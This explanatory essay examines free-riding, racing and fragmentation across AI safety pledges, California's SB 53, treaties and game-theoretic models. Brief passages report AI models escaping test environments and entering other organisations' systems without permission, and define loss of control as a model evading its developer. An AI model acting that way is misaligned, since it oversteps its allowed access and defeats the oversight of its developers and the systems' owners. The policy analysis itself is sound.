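# Free-riding and fragmentation in AI safety rules that mix voluntary pledges, treaties and national laws

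## The layers of AI safety rules and whom they bind

AI safety rules are the pledges, company policies, statutes and treaties through which companies and governments try to keep the most capable AI models from doing serious harm. AI companies have made promises, the European Union and several US states have passed laws, Chinese regulators have issued rules, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, has drawn up a treaty. This mixture is a layered regime, meaning a set of binding and non-binding rules on one subject that apply at the same time to different actors. Two developers of equally capable models can owe very different duties, depending on where they do business, how much they earn and what they have signed. This unevenness raises two worries, that those with lighter duties benefit from the restraint of others and that the patchwork itself does damage.

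### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. A rule needs a usable test for which models it covers, and rule-makers have chosen different tests. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a pledge that companies signed at the Seoul summit and that the policy archive AGORA holds, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. California's state law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses computing power instead. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a general-purpose model is a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

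The comparison stays current as the field advances, but people can dispute which models qualify. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but a threshold based on that number can miss a more efficient model that matches the most advanced ones, and it becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. California's legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

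SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, which people in the field call loss of control. It might also, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

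Milder versions of the last two have already occurred. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed tests in which their models also reached beyond the test environment. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the lawmakers behind the strongest state laws, called such reports a warning shot.

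Harms like these can spread beyond the state that regulates the developer. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can copy them abroad as a file. A model on a company's own servers can take requests from other countries. An intrusion travels over the same networks as any other traffic, and an engineered pathogen would spread as natural ones do. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that domestic rules alone cannot deal with the risks, because AI is developed and used on a global scale.

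### Soft and hard law on three scales

Soft law consists of written commitments that no court or regulator can enforce as such, including company pledges, summit declarations and codes of conduct. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as statutes and treaties in force. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* identifies enforcement as the weakness of soft law, because compliance depends on reputation, public scrutiny and a company's internal governance, and a firm under enough commercial pressure can ignore the rule. Soft law's strength is speed, since revising a guideline doesn't require legislation.

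The two-way split hides much variation. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces it with three scales. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it. A rule can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise even though the states that signed it expressly denied it legal force.

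Precision and delegation can substitute for each other. Drivers under a speed limit of 50 miles per hour know in advance what they may do. A ban on reckless driving also works, but only because a court can decide afterwards what was reckless. Where no court or agency has the authority to interpret a vague rule, the actors it governs interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues observe that this is usual between countries, and it is also usual for AI pledges.

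The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new official name for AI) is among the least binding of these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no legal force (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). It calls for "robust internal controls" (The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*) and lets each company decide what counts as robust. It also provides for outside auditors and an independent board committee, but each company engages its own auditor and designates its own committee, and no court or public agency is involved.

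SB 53 is closer to the other end. It binds every company that fits its definitions, whether or not the company agreed. Much of it is precise. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's Attorney General can enforce the law by suing frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue for up to $1 million per violation. The central duty is much looser. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they set their own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous and choose the precautions to take when a model crosses them.

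None of the three scales measures how much a rule demands or whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues left out the first because a declaration without legal force could have the same content as a treaty, and the second because defining law by compliance would prevent researchers from asking whether law improves compliance. They left that question open for agreements without strong delegation, noting only that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that states, at least, think legal form matters.

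The voluntary pledge that AI companies made in Seoul is in one respect more demanding than SB 53, a binding California law. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. SB 53 itself contains no such ban, and its maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it.

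### The layers

Six layers bear on frontier models:

- Company pledges, such as the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, commit the companies that sign them, by their word alone.
- Company safety policies commit the company that wrote them, which can also rewrite them.
- The EU AI Act binds companies that offer AI models or systems in the European Union, wherever they come from; its code of practice commits only the companies that sign it.
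- US state laws such as SB 53 bind frontier developers, with heavier duties for those above a revenue line.
- Chinese rules on generative AI, in Pasqua's description, bind companies whose services face the public.
- The Council of Europe convention will bind the states that ratify it, once it is in force.

Scholars call the international part of such a collection a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international rules and bodies on one subject with no single authority over them. Besides the convention, the AI complex includes principles from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich states), a recommendation from the UN agency UNESCO, a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies and a new scientific panel at the United Nations. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, see a risk of duplication and even contradiction,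 whereas Kerry and colleagues prefer many centres of governance to one.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state only with that state's consent, which usually comes in steps. First, a representative signs the treaty, making the state a signatory. Signing records the state's support for the text and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. After whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, the state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding. Ratification makes the state a party, but the treaty's terms bind it only from the date the treaty enters into force, typically once a set number of states have ratified. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) codifies these steps, which can take years. States concluded the convention itself in May 1969, and it entered into force in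 January 1980.

When a state signs or ratifies a treaty, it may attach a reservation that exempts it from a particular provision or changes how that provision applies to it. The Vienna Convention does not allow reservations that the treaty forbids or that conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Within those limits, two parties to the same treaty can have different duties.

Negotiators also write terms into treaties that soften the obligations. Abbott and colleagues cite the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund, under which members need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

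Parties must perform a treaty in good faith, even where it conflicts with their domestic law. But a treaty doesn't bind states that never joined, and it normally binds private companies only through domestic laws that a party passes. Under the general rule that Abbott and colleagues describe, only a state injured by a breach may complain about it. This rule suits trade disputes, where the injured exporter is easy to identify, but lax supervision of an AI developer injures no particular state until something goes wrong.

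### How soft law hardens

Legislators can turn a voluntary practice into law. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and sixteen months later California made publication a legal duty in SB 53. According to the statute's opening findings, the law was needed because major developers already published such frameworks as a best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Unlike a pledge, which covers only its signatories, the statute covers any company that fits its description, including one that refused to sign anything. Pasqua traces a similar path in Europe, from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019 to the EU AI Act. The signatories of the White House accord also acknowledged in its text that its steps might one day become law.

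A pledge may also take the place of a law. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats hard and soft law as alternatives and antagonists as well as complements. According to Basu, the US government used the White House accord to make industry self-regulation its formal response to a series of AI safety failures, which fits the description of soft law as an alternative to hard law.

Consumer law instead punishes deception, without making the promise itself binding. Many countries forbid companies to mislead their customers, and a public promise that a company does not keep can count as misleading. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, has used its power over deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Such a case needs a statement specific enough to be false and important enough to sway a customer,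 so "We take safety seriously" would probably be too vague.

SB 53 applies this idea to frontier AI. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and it exposes a large developer to a fine for departing from its own framework. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. California partly addressed this problem by making the framework compulsory and requiring a company that materially changes it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but companies still largely decide how much their frameworks promise.

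### Free-riding, leakage and fragmentation

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without doing one's share. If most developers delay a release to fix a dangerous flaw, the risk of catastrophe falls for everyone, including the developer that did not wait and took the customers. Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to places or actors that the restriction does not cover, as when one model refuses a user's request and another answers it. Fragmentation means that rules on one subject are split among many instruments that differ in content, membership or enforcement.

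Any of these problems can occur without the others. Suppose that two developers in two countries train equally capable models. One country requires an outside laboratory to test each model for help with weapons. The other requires the developer's own staff to run a longer series of tests and give the results to a regulator. The rules are fragmented, and a company active in both countries has to pay for both procedures. But if the procedures cost about the same and catch the same dangers, neither developer is free-riding on the other, and neither has a reason to move to the other country.

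If a single unenforced pledge, signed by both developers, replaced the two laws, the rules would no longer be fragmented. But one developer could free-ride by skipping the tests while the other tested its model. Leakage would occur in a different case, where only one country has a law and the developer there moves its training to the other country.

Existing rules include both kinds of case. SB 53 and the Council of Europe convention differ in almost everything, but Sabbah and Uziel point out that the California law covers frontier developers, while the convention mostly covers AI applications in the public sector. A government office under the convention gains no advantage over a developer by having different duties. The Seoul commitments are the reverse case, because the same text applies to every signatory. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish a safety policy, and *Common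 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have done so.

A company free-rides when it trains frontier models, skips the precautions, and profits because its rivals take them. The shortfall does not yet prove free-riding, because a signatory that trains no frontier model has little to restrain. A company that does publish a policy can still ignore it.

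## Why partial rules invite free-riding, and when a patchwork does harm

A numerical example shows why free-riding is tempting. Ten identical developers each decide whether to make a safety effort, such as delaying a model's release until outside testers have finished with it. The effort costs the developer 3.5 units of money and lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt all ten. That reduction is worth 1 unit to each of them, including the one that paid.

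A developer that acts alone gives up 3.5 to gain 1. This is true whatever the others do, because their efforts benefit it equally whether or not it makes its own. If all ten follow their own interest, none makes the effort and each gets 0. If all ten made it, each would get 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. If one of them then quit, it would get 9 from the other nine efforts, and the rest would fall to 5.5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated than if none did.

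Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, blames the incentive to free-ride for the weakness of climate treaties. Most of the damage from a country's emissions falls on other countries, and no country has to join a treaty. A developer has much the same incentive to decline a voluntary AI pledge.

### A coalition that holds without a court

If a court could enforce a contract among the ten, they would all sign it and get 6.5 each. Countries have no such court for most of their agreements. Barrett (1994) therefore asked, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, which agreements can last without outside enforcement. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

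Suppose some of the ten developers form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group. A coalition of three wouldn't make the effort, because each member would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. With four members, each would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the coalition would make the effort. The six outsiders would then get 4 each without making any effort themselves.

This coalition of four is self-enforcing. If one member leaves, the effort is no longer worthwhile for the other three, so they stop and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes this as a carrot and a stick, because the coalition does more when a member joins and less when one leaves, even though doing less also hurts the remaining members. An outsider that joined the four would drop from 4 to 1.5, so a coalition of five falls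 apart, because any member can get 4 by leaving while the other four continue.

Under this arrangement, the four developers that make the effort get 0.5 each and the other six get 4 each, for a total of 26. The total would be 65 if all ten made the effort, but each developer would rather be one of the six.

The coalition grows if the effort costs more, but by then there is little left to gain:

| Cost of the effort | Members of the coalition | Total for all ten developers | Total if all ten made the effort |
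|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would gain the most, a result he calls depressing. He also warns against measuring success by membership, because countries can write a treaty so weak that they all join and comply but still contribute too little. If the ten developers signed a pledge to make a different effort, one that costs 0.9 and is worth 1 to each of them, membership and compliance would be perfect, but each developer would have made that effort anyway.

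### Clubs and minimum participation

A penalty on outsiders can restore full participation. If the other nine developers make the effort, the tenth saves the cost of 3.5 by skipping it but loses the benefit of 1 from its own effort, for a net gain of 2.5. Any penalty above 2.5 removes that gain. With a penalty of 3, a developer that quits gets 9 − 3 = 6, less than the 6.5 it had, so all ten stay in and none incurs the penalty.

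Nordhaus proposed a climate club on this principle. Members would keep their price of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed level, such as $25 a ton, and charge a small tariff, perhaps 2 per cent, on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, fairly low tariffs bring most of the world into the club if the agreed carbon price is no higher than $50 a ton. Staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, while its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage elsewhere. Without a penalty, the only stable coalitions in the model cut emissions very little.

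Tariffs work as a penalty because, up to a point, they benefit the country that charges them. By contrast, if the nine remaining developers stopped their own precautions to punish the tenth for quitting, they would lose 5.5 each. Some AI treaty proposals would instead deny outsiders advanced chips, but sellers would lose sales, so outsiders may doubt that the boycott will last.

Barrett makes a related point about the ozone treaty, whose members restrict trade with outsiders. The threat of restrictions was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move abroad. Such leakage undermines a country acting alone, but here it helped hold the group together. He is less hopeful about climate change, and warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Fairness also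 matters, because a country that gains nothing from an agreement is not free-riding when it stays out. Barrett argues that penalties often need to come with compensation.

Penalties also tend to grow with the number of members imposing them. Suppose each member's boycott lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4. An outsider facing six members loses 2.4 and still prefers to stay out, but one facing seven loses 2.8 and joins. A club of eight therefore grows to ten, while a club of four stays at four. Barrett similarly describes treaties with trade sanctions as agreements that each country wants to join if enough others do. *Earth stewardship* notes that the dilemma also disappears without penalties if each country prefers to do its part once a majority has committed.

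A minimum participation clause helps here because the treaty takes effect only after a set number of parties have joined. If the threshold is eight, an early signatory has no obligations under the treaty until seven others join, so it doesn't risk bearing the burden with only a few others.

A clause without a penalty achieves less. Suppose the ten developers agree to start only if all of them sign. Each then gets 6.5 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, so everyone should sign. But if one refuses, the other nine can drop the clause and get 5.5 each instead of nothing, and the holdout knows this. The rest would be tempted to waive any threshold above four. They would keep a threshold of four, because three developers going ahead would lose money. The clause therefore produces only the coalition of four that they could have formed without it.

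### Repetition and size

Real developers interact repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation. If they are patient enough, each one's threat to stop cooperating once anyone else does can in theory keep all ten in. Barrett objects that parties can renegotiate. After one defection, the other nine would do better to forgive than to carry out the threat, which would lower their payoff by 5.5 a round, and the defector can count on that. This objection applies only to three or more players. Because two can still sustain full cooperation, it favours agreements between a few leading developers or states.

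Differences in size also change the result. Each effort in the example produces 10 in total, so a developer that received 4 of that 10 would make the effort without any agreement. In Nordhaus's simplified model, a country acting alone sets its carbon price at its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions. With the actual sizes of national economies, the average carbon price is about 12 per cent of the ideal one. Frontier AI is more concentrated than the world economy, so free-riding among developers should be milder. But most victims of a catastrophe would not be AI developers, so even ten developers cooperating perfectly would do too little if they counted only their own losses.

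The example also treats effort as all or nothing. When members can choose how much to do, each is expected to do more as the coalition grows, and leaving becomes more tempting. In Nordhaus's version with identical countries and adjustable effort, no coalition larger than three is stable, a result he calls the small coalition paradox.

### Total effort, the least careful developer and the single best effort

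In the cases so far, every effort has added the same amount to everyone's safety. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* separates this kind of case from two others, and Anomaly's (2009) review gives Barrett's examples. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of many countries. Eradicating polio depends on every country, because the disease can spread again from the last one that has it. Deflecting an asteroid takes one capable country.

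AI safety includes all three. Accidents at separate laboratories fit the first. If each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is a little under 10 per cent, and a developer that halves its own chance lowers that figure by about half a percentage point. Its rivals benefit too, without paying for the safety work, as in the original example.

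Preventing deliberate misuse is closer to eradicating polio, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that gives it, and will look for the least careful developer. Suppose the effort is worth 10 to each developer if all ten make it, and nothing if even one does not. When the other nine make the effort, the tenth gets 6.5 by joining them and 0 by skipping it, so it has no reason to free-ride. But if it expects any other developer to skip, it expects the 3.5 it would put in to be wasted, so it skips too. It is therefore stable for all ten to make the effort, and also for none of them to. Inspections that reassure each developer about the others can therefore do more good than penalties. A minimum participation clause set at ten is also credible, since nine developers have no reason to go ahead without the tenth.

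This reassuring result holds only if every developer values the shared protection enough to contribute. A developer that values it at 3 rather than 10 won't spend 3.5 on it, and its refusal makes the other nine developers' efforts worthless. A payment of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade it to contribute, and the other nine would then gain 6.5 each.

Published safety research is like deflecting an asteroid, because one success serves everyone. Once one laboratory has published a better way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it, and repeating the work would add little. Suppose there are ten developers, and the result is worth 4 to each and costs 3.5 to produce. Any one of them gains by producing it alone. The other nine benefit for free, which does no harm as long as someone does the work. Free-riding becomes a problem when each developer waits for another to go first,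 or when the result is worth only 1 to each. In the second case, no developer would fund the work alone, although ten equal contributions of 0.35 would cover the cost and leave each with a gain of 0.65.

These distinctions matter for whether AI safety is a global public good at all. To economists, a global public good benefits people in every country, nobody can be kept from enjoying it, and one country's use does not diminish it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to consider whether the idea helps with advanced AI. A lower risk of an engineered pandemic meets the definition well, and calling it a public good gives countries a reason to share the cost. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes for paying customers doesn't meet it, because the developer can limit that benefit to people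 who pay. Anomaly's criticism of Barrett, who counts human rights as a global public good, raises another difficulty. The framework works best where everyone recognises the outcome as a benefit. Governments agree that a pandemic would be bad, but they disagree about which political speech a safe model should refuse to produce.

### Racing

A free-rider wants its rivals to be careful but hopes to avoid the cost itself, whereas a racing developer cuts safety to get ahead. The racing developer may do this even when its rivals are careless too, because otherwise it would lose. In the ten-developer example, if skipping the effort also won customers worth 2, a developer that quit would get 11 instead of 9, and the penalty needed to keep it from quitting would rise from 2.5 to 4.5.

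*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

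Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. But lower safety also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears.

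More information usually makes the race more dangerous. In the first of these cases, if each team knows both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a narrow lead cuts safety to keep it. Rules that require openness should therefore distinguish between disclosing precautions and disclosing how close a rival is. The model leaves out much else, including any chance to build trust during the race.

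The teams in this model race even though a disaster would hurt them all equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* goes further and finds that the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Each player would suffer it whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting the other side move first.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to measure separately how much risk comes from laboratories competing for commercial leadership and how much comes from each ignoring the harm to the others. Gan models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch it to 69 months and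 cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent. Removing the competition alone would achieve more than 90 per cent of that reduction in risk. That share falls to 65 per cent when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two causes, and to 44 per cent when he also lowers the starting risk to 25 per cent.

These figures follow from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would devote half their computing power to research, as in the scenario, so the contest's large role is partly built in. His comparison of policies is more useful. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule for all three. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in the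 model it does not slow the race.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because knowing that a rival is close increases the pressure, while having all of the rival's findings removes its lead. But Gan cautions that in practice laboratories publish late and incompletely, and that their findings also reach foreign competitors.

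### When developers pay for their own accidents

Safety is partly a private good. Developers can lose customers and face lawsuits if their models cause accidents, and careful testing can improve their products. If skipping the effort exposed a developer in the example to an expected loss of 3, making the effort would save it that 3 and bring the usual benefit of 1. The total of 4 would exceed the cost of 3.5, so no agreement would be necessary.

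This argument is most convincing for ordinary failures, after which the company survives to pay for the damage. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its private loss is smallest relative to the harm in the largest catastrophes. Private losses may also influence behaviour less than expected in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

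Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new study. The players were also individuals in a short game, without the lawyers, insurers and shareholders of an AI company. Still, the result counts against relying on liability alone once competitors are already developing unsafely.

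Voluntary commitments with a sanction for breaking them are another option. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. Precautions take money and time. A disaster wipes out the winnings of the developer that took the risk but harms nobody else. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, taking the risk is best for the pair when the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, both choose safety on their own. Between those levels, both would be better off developing safely, but they drift towards unsafe development because developers in the model copy whoever is doing well.

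Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect if both agree. If one developer then breaks it, either an outside institution slows that developer down or the other developer does, perhaps losing some speed itself. A developer that never committed is not punished, but its more cautious rivals will not hold back for it. Han and colleagues find that this reduces unsafe development in the middle range without suppressing it where risks are low. Punishing everyone who takes risks can do worse, because it also stops risk-taking that would have benefited both developers.

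The result depends on the sanction. When punishment is weak or also harms the punisher, developers that promise safety and then cheat can survive in the model. California's SB 53 fines developers for departing from their published frameworks, so it resembles this design more than an unenforced pledge does, although the law makes the framework compulsory. The case for leaving uncommitted developers alone is weaker, because it assumes that a disaster harms only the risk-taker. If bystanders can be hurt, a gamble that suits both developers may be bad for everyone else.

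### The dispute over fragmentation

Whether one comprehensive agreement would be better than many partial ones depends on more than free-riding. Critics of fragmentation worry about forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body has the most convenient rules. In *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue that fragmentation favours powerful states, which prefer many narrow agreements and occasional conferences to permanent institutions, and switch venues when weaker states gain influence. Weaker states find it hard to trade support across issues when each issue has its own forum. Fragmentation may also leave some risks with no body responsible for them.

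In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) find considerations for and against centralising AI governance. A central body could have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and discourage forum shopping. It could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might keep important countries from joining. They judge that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

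The philosopher Luciano Floridi is more worried about the number of non-binding texts. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he argues that each declaration loses force as more appear without enforcement, much as money loses value when a central bank prints too much. In his version of the boy who cried wolf, the danger is real, but listeners learn that nothing happens after the alarm. Officials can then present the declarations as progress, and the public may think that someone has the problem under control.

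Floridi distinguishes soft law that prepares the way for binding rules from soft law that takes their place. To identify the first kind, he suggests looking for a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties assigned to named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He counts the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi as substitutes by these tests. The OECD's principles do better because the organisation already reviews its members and the EU drew on the principles for its AI Act.

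Floridi says his claim would fail if successive declarations turned out to have made binding agreements more likely. The company commitments made at Seoul, which California partly turned into law, are a partial counterexample. But California is one state acting under its own law. Floridi's argument is about binding agreements between countries, and the summits have not yet led to one.

States can also use soft law to undermine hard law. Shaffer and Pollack expect this where powerful states disagree about who should gain from a rule, because a state that dislikes a binding rule can promote a softer text with different content and cite that instead. Companies can do something similar with domestic law. Suppose a legislature is about to impose a penalty of 3 on any of the ten developers that skips the safety effort. If the developers persuade it to accept an unenforced pledge instead, their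 total falls from 65 to 26 with only a single coalition of four, or to 0 if no coalition forms.

Defenders of a patchwork reply that a comprehensive agreement may never arrive. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily as knowledge changes and treat different parts of a problem differently. A few willing countries can act without waiting for the rest. Governments can compare the results of different rules, and if one institution fails, the others can continue. Floridi accepts that overlapping institutions can encourage experiments and provide a backup, but only if they interact enough to keep their rules consistent, and he sees little of that in AI so far.

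A patchwork can outperform a single agreement. If eight of the ten developers form two separate coalitions of four, each member benefits from eight efforts and gets 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, while the two outsiders get 8 each. Members stay because if one left, its three former partners would stop and it would get only 4 from the other coalition. The total is 52, twice what one coalition of four achieves. If the two coalitions merged, a member would gain by leaving, since it would get 7 from the remaining seven. In Nordhaus's model, ten identical countries similarly settle into five pairs and double the average carbon price they would choose separately, though the result is still only a fifth of the ideal.

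Those two coalitions are worth having because every effort adds to the total. But someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so eight careful developers in two well-run agreements provide no protection if either of the two developers outside them offers such a model.

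## Company pledges and safety policies, from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

Governments have obtained three major safety pledges from AI companies. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Companies made the second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

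None of these pledges carries a penalty, so a company that breaks one risks little more than its reputation. Even that risk depends on whether outsiders can tell, which varies a good deal among the three texts.

### From eight commitments to four layers

In the 2023 commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack each major new model in search of dangers, a practice called red-teaming. These tests would look in particular at weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would mark AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems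 such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

In the July version, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, they did not cover a company's next model if it merely matched GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, applied them instead to any model more powerful than the company's own current best. This brought in developers behind the frontier, but the new text was also softer. For example, companies would share information only in a manner consistent with their "contractual obligations", which they negotiate themselves.

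The Seoul commitments are narrower and firmer. A signatory has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do when a model reaches one. According to a note in AGORA's copy of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies promised to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. They may also withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

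The 2026 accord has one page of text, which The Tribune quotes at length. It describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
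3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15, then 16 with Apple | 16, later 20 | 6 |
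| Task with a deadline | None | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None |
| Duty to stop | None | Yes, if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | None |
| Role of outsiders | External red-teaming | Company explains their role, if any | Auditor that the company picks |
| Publication | Reports on significant new models | Framework and its implementation, with exceptions | No duty to publish audits |
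| Penalty | None | None | None |

The 2026 accord is the most recent of the three pledges and covers the fewest companies. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed all three. The accord's sixth signatory, Elon Musk's company xAI, had joined at Seoul. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first two pledges but not the accord. The French developer Mistral and the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments did not sign the accord either. Fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories are missing from it, though they did not necessarily refuse, since the White House had little reason to invite a Korean or Emirati company to an American pledge.

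### What "believe" and "will" commit a signer to

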